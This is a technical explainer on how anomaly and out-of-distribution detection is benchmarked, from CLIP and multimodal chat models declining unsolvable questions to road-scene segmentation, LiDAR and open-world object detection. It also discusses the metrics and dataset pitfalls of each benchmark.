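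When CLIP is given only a list of class names, ImageNet-X tests whether it can reject images of classes that aren't on the list. CoOp and NegPrompt are also fine-tuned on images, which don't include the unknown classes. Neither test measures how the models handle classes missing from pretraining, because CLIP was very likely pretrained on pictures of most ImageNet classes.

### Questions without a right answer

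A multimodal chat model takes a picture and a question and replies in text, so it has no fixed list and usually no score to threshold. Testers can still give it a task whose right answer is missing. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), by Atsuyuki Miyai and colleagues, does this with multiple-choice questions in three ways:

- **Absent answer:** the options don't include the correct one. A picture of a horse comes with the question "Which animal is this?" and the options "cow", "sheep" and "dog".
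- **Incompatible answers:** the options don't fit the question, such as a list of colours for the same question.
- **Incompatible question:** the question doesn't fit the picture, such as "What colour is the horse?" for an empty road.

The model should decline to answer in all three cases. The absent-answer test is close to Miller and colleagues' second run, with the answer options in place of CLIP's list. It measures whether the model avoids choosing the nearest option, and the object can be entirely familiar. The incompatible question tests more directly whether a model will describe an object that isn't there.

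Most of the models that Miyai and colleagues tested, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-Next-34B, had trouble with these questions. LLaVA-1.5 did adequately on the ordinary versions but often answered when it should have declined. All of these models are at least two years old, so the results can't show how often current ones make the same mistakes.

The test is easy to repeat on newer models. Its questions come from MMBench, a general benchmark sorted by ability. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, notes that adapting other benchmarks takes little work. It adds that a good model must also answer the solvable version, since a model that always declines would pass every unsolvable question.

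Counting a pair as correct only if the model handles both versions prevents this. Suppose a model answers 80% of the ordinary questions correctly and declines 60% of the altered ones. It could get both right in anywhere from 40% to 60% of pairs, depending on how the successes overlap, so the paired score can't be calculated from the separate averages. The report also needs to include the wording of the prompt, because a model that may choose "none of the above" has an easier task than one that has to object without being invited to.

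A model can also fail these tests because of problems that a little more training might fix. *CLIP-UP* (2025) proposes a lightweight addition that teaches existing models to withhold answers in all three cases. Such an improvement would show that a model has become better at declining to answer, which is useful, but it would not show how the model handles objects missing from its pretraining data.

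### Finding objects that are missing from pretraining

To make claims about new objects, testers need objects that the pretraining data doesn't contain. A product that first appeared after the data cutoff is a good candidate, because no earlier photograph of it can exist. It may still belong to a familiar class, however. A newly released phone is a new object, but not a new class if the system only has to label it "phone". The test may also be invalid for the next version of the model, which may have been trained on pictures of the product. Developers would have to disclose the data cutoff for every stage of training.

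Private industrial images stay unseen for longer, provided that nobody publishes them, but the classes they show may not be new to the model. The almond images in ICONIC-444 came from a sorting machine's camera, for example, but the web has many other pictures of almonds. Unreleased parts or prototypes are better for testing unseen classes, although other researchers can't check the results without access to them.

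If the pretraining data is open, testers can search it. A near-duplicate search finds copies of the test pictures, which matters if the model may have memorised them, but it won't find different pictures of the same class. To find those, testers have to compare classes. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) does this for video by removing test actions that resemble a pretraining class in meaning or appearance. Comparing names alone can miss an overlap when two datasets describe the same action differently. With billions of captioned pictures, testers would have to search the captions for each name and its synonyms, then look at the images most similar to the test pictures. This can still miss an object that is in the background but not in the caption.

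Often the search will find at least a few pictures of every class, and removing all those classes would leave nothing to test. The tester can instead keep them and report results by exposure, for example with separate FPR@95 values for unknown classes that appear in no captions, in fewer than a hundred, and in a hundred or more. If the rates are similar, exposure probably matters little for that detector. If the rate is much higher for the rare classes, the overall average understates the detector's false positive rate on new objects.

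Nobody outside the company can do this count for a closed model, so outside testers have to rely on new products and private objects. Running NegLabel on such objects with and without their true names would also test what the Fi-ImageNet-1k experiment left untested. If the right name still brought FPR@95 down to around 14%, the vocabulary would be the bottleneck for new objects too. If the name made little difference, the problem would be that the model doesn't know what the object looks like, which a longer word list couldn't fix.

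## Testing segmentation with unfamiliar objects on the road

The tests so far classed whole pictures as known or unknown. When a box is on the road, only the box is unknown and the rest of the picture is familiar, and the vehicle must locate the box. The detector therefore scores every pixel, and testers compare the scores with a mask on which annotators have outlined the unfamiliar objects. In this field, the anomaly is usually the positive class, and a high score means anomalous.

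### Pixel measures

At any threshold, precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. Average precision (AP) summarises all thresholds. As the threshold falls, recall rises in steps from $R_{n-1}$ to $R_n$, and AP weights the precision $P_n$ at each step by the size of the step:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

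The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

Random scores give an AP equal to the share of scored pixels that are anomalous, and this share varies a lot between test sets. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two sets that are now standard. Anomalies make up about 14% of the scored pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and about 0.3% in RoadObstacle21. MSP had an AP of 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21, only twice the chance level, and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, about fifty times the chance level. The lower AP is therefore arguably the better result.

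### Four ways to get an object into the scene

The most direct way is to photograph real objects on a real road, so that the light, shadows and contact with the ground are also real. Lost and Found did this in German streets with the same setup as Cityscapes, so its pictures look much like the training data of most street-scene networks. But people have to place the objects safely and outline them by hand, and filming is an easy way to get more images from each scene. Many of the 1,203 test images are therefore neighbouring video frames, and the test set covers only 13 scenes and nine types of object.

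Staged objects also all lie on the road, so a detector can find them by looking for gaps in the road surface, whether or not it responds to unfamiliar things. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes a detector built partly on this idea. It draws a polygon around the road, treats holes in the road mask as candidates, and uses CLIP to discard cars and pedestrians. Yan and Elger report that it had the highest AP in their comparison on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found. Looking for holes is a sensible way to avoid obstacles, but a high score from this method is weak evidence that it can recognise unfamiliar things elsewhere in the scene.

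Pasting objects into existing images takes much less work than photographing them on the road. Fishyscapes Static overlays objects from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, on Cityscapes images, and the outline of each cut-out serves as the ground-truth mask. A pasted sheep may float above the road or be lit from the wrong side, and its edges and sharpness may not match the surroundings. A detector can respond to any of these flaws. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports that three detectors, before any post-processing, had an AP between 96.6% and 98.0% on Fishyscapes Static, but between 40.6% and 81.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the objects are real. The real objects are also very small, so pasting may explain only part of the gap. Pasting in known objects, such as cars from other photographs, would help check this, because a detector that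 flags those cars is reacting to the pasting.

Simulation avoids the edges left by pasting cut-out objects into photographs. StreetHazards and AnoVox place unusual objects in computer-generated streets, where the program draws object and background together and can label every pixel correctly. The developers of the benchmark behind StreetHazards wanted objects to fit naturally into their surroundings, according to V7 Labs' *A benchmark for anomaly segmentation*. Building the virtual world takes work, but each further frame takes very little, and nobody has to place obstacles on a real road. Chan and colleagues object that such images are unrealistic and don't represent what can happen on real roads. The whole scene may also be unfamiliar to a network trained on real streets, so a fair test needs a network trained in the simulator, and the result then doesn't measure the network used in the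 car. Textures are another concern, because a network could detect an object only because its 3D model has coarser or finer textures than the rest of the street.

The last way is to collect real photographs of unusual scenes. RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, has 100 such images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of object including animals and strange vehicles. Searching the web takes less work than staging scenes, but at least three people reviewed each labelled image, and researchers can't choose exactly which object appears at what distance. People tend to take these photographs because of the unusual object, so the anomalies are often large and prominent. They cover 4.1% of the image on average, compared with 0.1% for the obstacles in RoadObstacle21. Every image also contains at least one anomaly, so researchers can't use the set to measure how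 often a detector raises an alarm on an ordinary street.

Web photographs also come from new cameras and countries, which can worsen a detector's performance even where nothing is anomalous. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 8.7% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and 87.0% on RoadAnomaly21. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor results of such methods to this change of setting, because the methods rely on Cityscapes statistics. Scenes staged with the training camera are therefore better for testing whether a detector can find new objects, while web photographs better test whether it can do so in a new setting.

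### What the annotators decide

Each of these sets has a third label besides "anomaly" and "not anomaly", usually called void. Void pixels are excluded from scoring, so flagging them doesn't affect a detector's result.

In RoadAnomaly21, an anomaly is anything that clearly fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes that most segmentation networks learn. Anything that fits a class is ordinary. Mountains, water and street lights don't fit any class either, but they are outside the test's scope, so annotators labelled them void, along with ambiguous regions.

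RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track, counts any object surrounded by road as an obstacle, known or unknown, so the label doesn't depend on whether a rickshaw is a car. Everything outside the road is void, and a patch of road that looks different still counts as road. The 327 images show 31 types of object, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, all chosen so that they would also count as anomalies.

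Marking everything off the road as void can greatly change a result. Suppose a one-megapixel image has 1,200 obstacle pixels, 390,800 road pixels and 608,000 pixels of buildings, trees and sky. A detector flags 1,140 of the obstacle pixels, 1% of the road pixels and 5% of the rest.

| Scored area | False alarms (pixels) | Precision | Share of ordinary pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road only | 3,908 | 22.6% | 1.0% |
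| Whole image | 34,308 | 3.2% | 3.4% |

The first row applies if the vehicle's planner discards alarms off the road. Otherwise, the benchmark leaves out nine tenths of the false alarms.

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi et al., October 2026), the newest of these datasets, combines both ideas. It defines anomalies as unknown physical obstacles that could cause a collision or hinder navigation. Its annotators label an object "outlier" if it is outside the 19 known classes and on or right next to the drivable surface. Permanent fixtures further away, such as benches and bus shelters, are labelled "other-object", which the benchmark doesn't score. A rubbish bin can therefore count as an anomaly at the kerb but go unscored on the far side of the pavement. This suits a vehicle that only needs to avoid obstacles, but the score doesn't show whether a detector also flags fixtures away from the road.

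Labeling errors also affect the score. The original Lost and Found treats children and bicycles as anomalies although Cityscapes contains both, so a network that correctly labels a child as a person is counted as missing an anomaly. Chan and colleagues removed these images and some with invalid annotations, which left 1,043 images and 1,709 objects. Papers call this version "LostAndFound-NoKnown", and results on it aren't comparable with those on the original.

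### Counting obstacles instead of pixels

The table compares two hypothetical detectors on an image with one obstacle of 90,000 pixels and nine of 1,000 pixels each, 99,000 in all. Both detectors perfectly outline whatever they find and raise no false alarms.

| The detector finds | Pixel recall | Object recall | Component $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the large obstacle | 91% | 10% | 0.18 |
| only the nine small ones | 9% | 90% | 0.95 |

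FPR95 doesn't solve this problem. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, a detector has to catch 94,050. It can do that with the large obstacle, four small ones and 50 pixels of a fifth, while missing practically half of the obstacles.

SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores components, which are connected regions of anomalous pixels. Take one true component and all the predicted components that touch it. Let $c$ be the number of its pixels that the prediction covers, $m$ the number that it misses, and $e$ the number of predicted pixels that lie on no true anomaly at all. The adjusted intersection over union is

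$$\text{sIoU} = \frac{c}{c + m + e}$$

The usual overlap measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the shared area by the combined area. sIoU excludes predicted pixels that fall on other true anomalies from the combined area, which matters when a detector merges neighbouring objects. For example, if two boxes of 1,000 pixels each are separated by 50 pixels of road, and one predicted region covers both boxes and the gap, the IoU with either box is 1,000/2,050, or 0.49, but the sIoU is 1,000/1,050, or 0.95. A vehicle can avoid the boxes equally well whether the system detects one obstacle or two.

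False alarms need a separate measure. For a predicted component $\hat k$, the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its pixels that lie on true anomalies. Given a threshold $\tau$, a true component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above $\tau$ and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted component is a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. Then

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

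and the benchmark averages $F_1$ over eleven values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Pixel-level and component-level results can differ widely. Maximized entropy, the best method in the original study, had strong pixel scores on RoadObstacle21 (an AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8%), but at $\tau = 0.5$ it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms. Methods can also rank differently at the two levels. SynBoost, which compares an image with a reconstruction of it, led a road-inpainting method by 18 points of AP, yet their average $F_1$ scores were almost the same (40.4% and 40.2%), and SynBoost missed more obstacles at $\tau = 0.5$ (185 against 131).

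Component measures also have weaknesses. A false alarm the size of a football lowers $F_1$ as much as one that blocks the whole lane, so removing small predicted regions can raise the score considerably. The benchmark's default procedure already discards predicted regions below 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 on the obstacle track, sizes based on the smallest true objects. The measures also need a single threshold on the pixel scores. By default, the benchmark picks the threshold with the best pixel $F_1$, which requires the ground truth and so slightly inflates every method's score. A real system also has to use a single threshold, which is why *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) uses component measures for its main comparison.

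### Separating one object from the next

OoDIS adds labels for individual objects to SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. A detector has to output a separate mask with a confidence score for each object, and AP then counts objects instead of pixels. The merged boxes from the example would fail because their overlap of 0.49 is below 0.5, the loosest requirement. Tests of object detectors use similar measures with bounding boxes instead of masks.

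SAFe, by Delić and colleagues, has the best recent results on OoDIS. It models the features of known classes, flags pixels with unlikely features, and uses SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model, to group those pixels into objects. The table compares its pixel-level and object-level results on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks.

| | Pixel AP | FPR95 | Object AP | Object AP at overlap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
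| Obstacle track | 95.5% | 0.04% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Anomaly track | 95.9% | 4.1% | 17.7% | 26.3% |

Its pixel AP is the highest in the paper's comparison on the obstacle track, but a method called UNO is slightly better on the anomaly track, at 96.3%. Pixel AP is already near its maximum on both tracks, while object AP is still low, especially on the anomaly track. That may be partly because the web photographs contain groups of animals, whose outlines are hard to separate, so a low object AP doesn't necessarily mean the system overlooked something dangerous. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, SAFe's object AP was 32.6%.

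Two further results show the limits of the pixel scores. SAFe's post-processing, which groups pixels with SAM3 and suppresses regions it identifies as road, vegetation or sky, raised pixel AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 60.4% to 81.3% but worsened FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. AP may have improved because most obstacles stood out more clearly, while FPR95 may have worsened because the grouping or suppression hid a few of them. The method also takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels over 100 metres.

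### Unfamiliar objects in laser scans

Many vehicles also carry LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, so testers can't just paste in a photograph. The LIDO benchmark instead inserts digital 3D models into real scans and adapts their points to the sensor, but Yan and colleagues note that this method can't fully reproduce the reflections, noise and occlusions of a physical object.

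Spotting the Unexpected (STU), from 2025, and DriveOSS use real objects on real roads.

| | STU | DriveOSS |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR scans | 9,982 | 12,661 |
| Conditions | clear daytime | clear, cloudy, night, rain, snow |
| Labels in scenes with anomalies | inlier, outlier, unlabelled | 19 known classes, outlier, unscored |
| Best AP | 35.7% (validation) | 12.6% (test) |
| Best FPR95 | about 10% (validation) | 32.7% (test) |

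*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) has the best recent AP on STU. It adds information from eight cameras to a LiDAR detector. Its main version has an AP of 35.7%, an AUROC of 97.2% and an FPR95 of 10.6%, and some variants have a slightly lower FPR95. The validation split contains about 194 million points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalies. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous points, the detector also flags 20.55 million ordinary ones. That averages about 10,500 false points and 42 correct ones per scan, so roughly one flagged point in 250 is correct. The paper compares its design variants on this same split, so the figures may be a little optimistic.

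On DriveOSS, no method is best by every measure. The network Mask4Former3D, using a score called RbA, had the highest AP, at 12.6%, because it ranked some anomalous points very high. But it ranked others at the very bottom, so its FPR95 was 100%, meaning that catching 95% of the anomalous points required flagging every ordinary point too. The detector from the LIDO project had the lowest FPR95 but an AP of only 4.4%.

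Because DriveOSS keeps the labels of known classes, researchers can also measure how anomaly detection affects the segmentation of those classes, which AP and AUROC alone would not reveal. Yan and colleagues set a threshold on the validation data that catches 95% of anomalous points, applied it to the test data, and relabelled every flagged point as "outlier". For the LIDO detector, the average overlap between predicted and true regions over the 19 known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, because so many ordinary points lost their correct labels. The overlap for the outlier class was 1.07%.

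Although DriveOSS covers varied weather, its results mostly reflect performance in clear conditions if all points count equally. Clear scenes make up 47% of the frames in the test set but contain 77% of its 1.16 million anomalous points, while snow scenes contain 8%. A detector that fails completely in snow would therefore lose at most 8 percentage points of recall, and the same problem arises with the nine small obstacles. Separate results for each condition would show such a failure.

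### Training on stand-in anomalies

Many detectors learn from artificial anomalies. Researchers usually take an object whose class isn't in Cityscapes from a photograph in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They resize the object at random and paste it into a Cityscapes training image. They then train the detector to give the object's pixels a high anomaly score, which is a pixel-level form of outlier exposure.

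The stand-ins overlap with the test objects to different degrees. COCO contains all twenty Pascal VOC classes, so training can cover both the classes in Fishyscapes Static and the pasting. RoadAnomaly21 has real photographs, but many of its anomalies are animals, and COCO has horses, cows, sheep and elephants. The obstacle track's stuffed toys overlap somewhat with COCO's teddy bears. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the boxes and pallets of Lost and Found differ substantially from COCO's objects.

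Their results follow this order fairly well. A plain classifier trained on COCO cut-outs had an AP of 91% to 93% on three sets with animals and unusual vehicles, 86.6% on the obstacle track and 73.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Small objects also lower AP, so overlap isn't the only explanation. But when Hölle and colleagues trained the classifier to be less certain about features its training data covered poorly, results improved the most on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where AP rose to 80.9% and FPR95 fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. This suggests that the plain classifier had partly learned what COCO objects look like.

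In 2021, the best method that used stand-ins had an AP of about 85% on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, while the best method without them had about 52%. SAFe uses no stand-ins and now matches or nearly matches the leading methods. However, it relies on DINOv3 and SAM3, two models pretrained on very large image collections that probably contain most of the test's object types. As with CLIP, leaving these objects out of later training doesn't make them new to the system.

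The cleanest report trains the same network with and without stand-ins and lists the results for overlapping and non-overlapping objects separately. In this invented example, 60 of 100 test objects belong to classes that were pasted in during training:

| | Objects in pasted classes found (of 60) | Other objects found (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stand-ins | 39 | 22 | 61% |
| With stand-ins | 57 | 20 | 77% |

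The total rises by 16 points, even though the detector has become slightly worse at finding objects it never trained on. Only the middle column tests it on unfamiliar objects. The first column measures how well it detects a class it has in effect learned, which still matters to someone who expects cows on the road.

Comparing published methods is harder because their other training data differs too. Hölle and colleagues note that UNO and a related method, EAM, took their stand-ins from ADE20K, which covers more kinds of object than COCO, and also trained on extra street scenes from Mapillary Vistas. A gain over a method that used only Cityscapes and COCO could come from either dataset. Baseline figures can also differ between papers. For the detector PixOOD on the RoadAnomaly dataset, Hölle and colleagues list an AP of 96.4%, and Delić and colleagues list 66.4% before post-processing.

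SegmentMeIfYouCan has a column showing whether a method needs outlier data, and Zhang and colleagues group methods similarly in their STU table. They add a footnote to their own entry because one stage of its training used artificial outliers generated in feature space. A yes-or-no column may not show such cases, or the use of anomalies for tuning. Maskomaly, which counts as training-free, builds part of its anomaly map from four of a segmentation network's hundred output masks. Its developers chose those four because they responded to anomalies, so the choice must have relied on examples of anomalies.

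## Testing object detectors with unknown objects

A classifier labels every image and a segmentation network scores every pixel, so a test always has some output to examine for an unfamiliar object. An object detector, however, usually generates about a thousand candidate boxes per image, scores each one for the known classes, and discards those below a confidence threshold. If no box on an unknown object passes the threshold, the output is the same as for an empty stretch of road.

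A detector can miss an unknown object, label it as a known class, or mark it as unknown. Only the last is right for a vehicle that has to avoid the object. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC. It produced the second outcome when it labelled an elephant "cow" with a score of 0.96.

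Missed objects are easier to overlook. Many methods leave the detector unchanged and only score the boxes it outputs, for example with MSP or energy. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, point out that such methods also miss any object the detector misses, because they can't score an object that has no box.

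### Objects that nobody labelled

Detection datasets have boxes only for a fixed list of classes. A training photograph of a labelled horse may also show an unlabelled zebra, which the detector is then trained to treat as background. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, describe this as a basic difference from classification, because the detector has already seen many "unknown" objects and learned to ignore them. If photographs of sofas also contain unlabelled dogs, a detector trained on them may miss dogs altogether, whereas a classifier may accept dogs as known.

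Earlier work divided classes into known ones, "known unknowns" that appear in training as negative examples, and "unknown unknowns" that don't appear in training. Dhamija and colleagues added "mixed unknowns" because detection datasets don't label everything in an image. COCO has labels for 80 classes, so a tester who treats some of them as unknown can at least count how often each appears in the training images and report results separately for rare and common ones.

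Missing labels also distort test results. Suppose an image shows ten unknown objects, and annotators have drawn boxes around four. A detector marks eight of the ten as unknown, including three of the four annotated ones. All eight detections are right, but five count as false alarms because they match no label, so the measured precision is 3/8, or 37.5%. The measured recall is 3/4, close to the true 8/10. This is why papers on unknown objects often report recall without precision. Measured recall can also be inaccurate if the annotated objects are larger or more common than the rest.

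One remedy is to use a dataset with complete labels. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) builds a test from GraspNet-1Billion, a fully labeled dataset made for robot grasping. But someone still has to decide what counts as an object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) raises the question of whether a car's tires are objects. If they are, a detector that draws one box around the car has missed the tires.

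A later version of the same paper, *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022), proposes limiting the unknowns to a broad class such as "animal". The detector learns some animals by name and has to mark any other animal as unknown. Annotators then know what to label, but the test doesn't measure whether the detector can recognize a mattress on the road as unknown.

### Open-set detection

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the first protocol for testing detectors with unknown objects. In its usual form, it has four steps:

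1. Train the detector on one set of classes, usually the 20 in Pascal VOC.
2. Run it on test images without unknown objects, set the threshold so that it finds a fixed share of the known objects (often 80%), and record the precision.
3. Add images that contain objects of other classes, usually from COCO, and calculate the precision again at the same recall.
4. Compare the two values.

The comparison gives the wilderness impact (WI). With $P_K$ as the precision on known-only images and $P_{K \cup U}$ as the precision after adding unknowns,

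$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1$$

Suppose the detector draws 1,000 boxes on the known-only images and 800 are correct, so its precision is 0.80. The tester then adds images that contain only unknown objects, and the detector draws 111 boxes with known labels on them. Precision falls to 800/1,111, or 0.72, and WI is 0.80/0.72 − 1 = 0.11. WI here equals the number of added errors divided by the original number of boxes (111/1,000).

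A detector that draws no boxes on the added images has a WI of 0, the ideal score. Dhamija and colleagues intended this, since they define a detector's job as finding objects from its own classes and ignoring everything else. That definition suits a program that counts cows in photographs, but a vehicle has to stop for an elephant even if its detector has no elephant class.

The same definition affects how they judge YOLO, a family of fast detectors. YOLO gives each region an "objectness" score, which its developers describe as the probability that the region contains a known object. Dhamija and colleagues found that the score is also high for many unknown objects. High scores for unknown objects are a fault if the detector should ignore them, but would be useful if it had to find them.

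### Open-world detection

Joseph and colleagues require the detector to mark unknown objects and then learn them. In their scenario, a person looks through the objects marked as unknown, labels the interesting ones, and the detector learns the new classes without forgetting the old ones. The benchmark simulates this with the 80 COCO classes:

1. In Task 1, train on 20 classes. The other 60 are unknown, though they may appear unlabelled in the training images.
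2. Test on images with objects from both groups. Measure accuracy on the known classes and count how many unknown objects the detector marks as unknown.
3. Provide labels for the next 20 classes, train on them, and fine-tune on a small balanced set of images so that the detector doesn't forget earlier classes.
4. Repeat the test with 40 and then 60 known classes. In Task 4 all 80 are known, so only the known classes are left to test.

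The benchmark provides the new labels on a fixed schedule, whether or not the detector found any of those objects. A detector that missed every truck in Task 1 still gets labelled trucks in Task 2, so the benchmark tests finding unknown objects separately from learning their classes.

Unknown recall (U-Rec) is the share of annotated unknown objects that the detector marks as unknown with a box whose intersection over union with the annotated box is at least 0.5. Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is the number of times the detector gives an unknown object a known label. This number grows with the size of the test set, so it can't be compared between datasets.

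Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced how a detector handled the 15,704 unknown objects in the Task 1 test set. When the detector had outputs only for the known classes, it placed a candidate box on 67.3% of the unknown objects and gave every boxed object a known label. It labelled 66% of the trucks "car", for example. Adding a "not known" output fixed nearly all of these labels, but the detector still found only 0.5% of the unknown objects.

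Recall of unknown objects was low because the detector keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and background had a higher "not known" score than unknown objects (a median of 0.84 against 0.69). For 61.1% of the unknown objects, the detector produced a well-placed box with the right label and then discarded it. Reversing the ranking raised unknown recall to 37.6%, and a ranker trained to predict how well a box fits an object raised it to 43.5%. Low recall therefore doesn't show that the network can't locate unknown objects.

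### When the best available answer is "object"

Zhang and colleagues also want the detector to assign each unknown object to a broader group, because an unfamiliar animal, unlike a fallen tree, may walk into the road. The groups are COCO's 12 supercategories, such as "animal" and "furniture". A group is available only if at least two of its classes are known, since with only one the detector couldn't distinguish the group from that class. If no available group fits, the correct label is "object".

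The table shows how often that is true. M-OWODB is the original benchmark, and S-OWODB is a later version that splits the classes by supercategory. Zhang and colleagues made R-OWODB by shuffling the 80 classes at random.

| Unknown test objects whose best available group is "object" | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-OWODB | 90.0% | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| S-OWODB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
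| R-OWODB (random split) | 54.2% | 17.1% | 0% |

The older benchmarks introduce most supercategories within a single task. In M-OWODB, dogs and horses are known in Task 1, so unknown zebras and elephants can still be classified as "animals". Task 2 introduces all the remaining animals, so none are unknown after that. A program that always answered "object" would be right at least 90% of the time on both older benchmarks.

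This probably matters for ordinary tests of unknown objects too. In S-OWODB, no unknown class shares a supercategory with a known one, so the test has few of the near unknowns that a detector is most likely to confuse with known classes. A low A-OSE on S-OWODB is therefore weak evidence that a detector can tell an unfamiliar vehicle from a car.

The random split only partly fixes this in Task 1, where "object" is still the best answer for over half of the unknowns. All five methods chose the right group for between 56% and 65% of the unknown objects that the detector had found. By Task 3, "object" is never the right answer, and the methods are much easier to tell apart, with scores ranging from 17.8% to 49.5%.

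Zhang and colleagues shuffled the classes only once, so their results don't show how much scores vary between random splits. The choice of split may matter a lot. The detector OrthogonalDet had a Task 1 unknown recall of 24.6% on both older benchmarks and 14.4% on R-OWODB, although R-OWODB also differs from them in its known classes and training images.

### Scoring only the boxes on "unknown" images

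The third protocol comes from research on OOD detection. Its standard benchmark has the same name as VOS, a training method introduced with it in 2022. The procedure is close to the one for classifiers:

1. Train a detector on Pascal VOC or on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes.
2. Run it on the matching test images and on images from COCO and OpenImages that supposedly contain no known classes.
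3. Keep the boxes above the detector's confidence threshold.
4. Treat every box on the first set as correct and every box on the second as wrong, whatever it contains.
5. Give each box an OOD score and calculate AUROC and FPR@95 over the boxes.

The test never compares the detector's boxes with the annotated positions of unknown objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows an image of camels in which the detector misses the camels and reports a car. The test only measures whether the OOD score flags the false car detection, so a detector can do well on it while missing every camel.

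Images in which the detector predicts no boxes are left out of the score. Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes predicted no boxes in 59% of the OpenImages pictures, so the published AUROC for that set covers only about 41% of them. The supposedly unknown images also contained known objects. For the Pascal VOC classes, Montoya and colleagues found 106 images with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables. The annotations in the dining table images covered only things like the cutlery and food, so a correct box around a table counted as an error.

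### Near, far and farther unknowns

To rebuild the benchmark, Montoya and colleagues automatically removed images with labelled known objects, then searched the rest by hand for unlabelled ones. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, they divided the remaining images into near and far unknowns and added more of each, which they also checked by hand. Zebras, for example, are near unknowns because they resemble horses, and laptops because they resemble televisions. The images for detectors trained on BDD100K became a third group, "farther", because they were less similar to the training data, according to a separate image model. The rebuilt benchmark has 7,767 images in six sets.

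The near set includes some odd classes, such as spoons, carrots and apples, which count as near because "dining table" is a known class. They are found on tables but don't look like them, so the near set mixes objects that look like known objects with objects that appear alongside them.

The new benchmark keeps AUROC and FPR@95, and adds unknown recall and precision. It also divides A-OSE by the number of annotated unknown objects so that values can be compared across datasets. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN on the COCO images with two scores. LaRD compares features from an earlier layer of the network with those of training objects. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the previous two.

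| Score and unknowns | AUROC | Marked unknown | Called known | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, near | 86.5% | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59% |
| Energy, far | 82.3% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80% |
| Energy, farther | 72.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95% |
| LaRD, near | 73.8% | 4.3% | 39.9% | 56% |
| LaRD, far | 68.6% | 3.1% | 17.5% | 79% |
| LaRD, farther | 96.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95% |

LaRD has its best AUROC on the farther unknowns, where the detector missed about 95% of the objects. The score separated the boxes very well, but the detector put hardly any boxes on unknown objects. The share of missed objects is nearly the same for both scores because it depends on the detector. A better score can only move objects between the two middle columns.

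Near unknowns were easier to find than far ones, the reverse of the usual result in classification. This may be because a detector trained to draw boxes around horses also draws them around zebras, and then often labels them as horses. Averaged over detectors and methods, about 14% of the near unknowns were correctly marked. Of the farther ones, about 3% were correctly marked with scores that use the detector's outputs, and about 9% with scores that use only its internal features.

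The near and far results come from the same networks, so comparing them is fair. The farther results come from detectors trained on different classes and on driving scenes. These detectors were also less accurate on their own known classes, so some of the drop from far to farther may have causes other than how unusual the objects are.

RT-DETR, a newer detector, marked 25.0% of the farther COCO objects as unknown with the Mahalanobis score, compared with 3.1% for Faster R-CNN. RT-DETR's result is harder to interpret because Montoya and colleagues started from a version pretrained on COCO, which had already learned to find many of these "unknown" classes from labelled boxes. On the farther OpenImages pictures, its recall was 14.9%.

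AUROC and FPR@95 have some use for evaluating detectors. Across all the experiments, they had absolute correlations of 0.56 to 0.70 with unknown recall and the other new measures, except unknown precision, with which they had no correlation. The recall figures depend on the confidence threshold, which the study set to maximize accuracy on known classes. A lower threshold would keep more boxes on unknown objects but also produce more false alarms.

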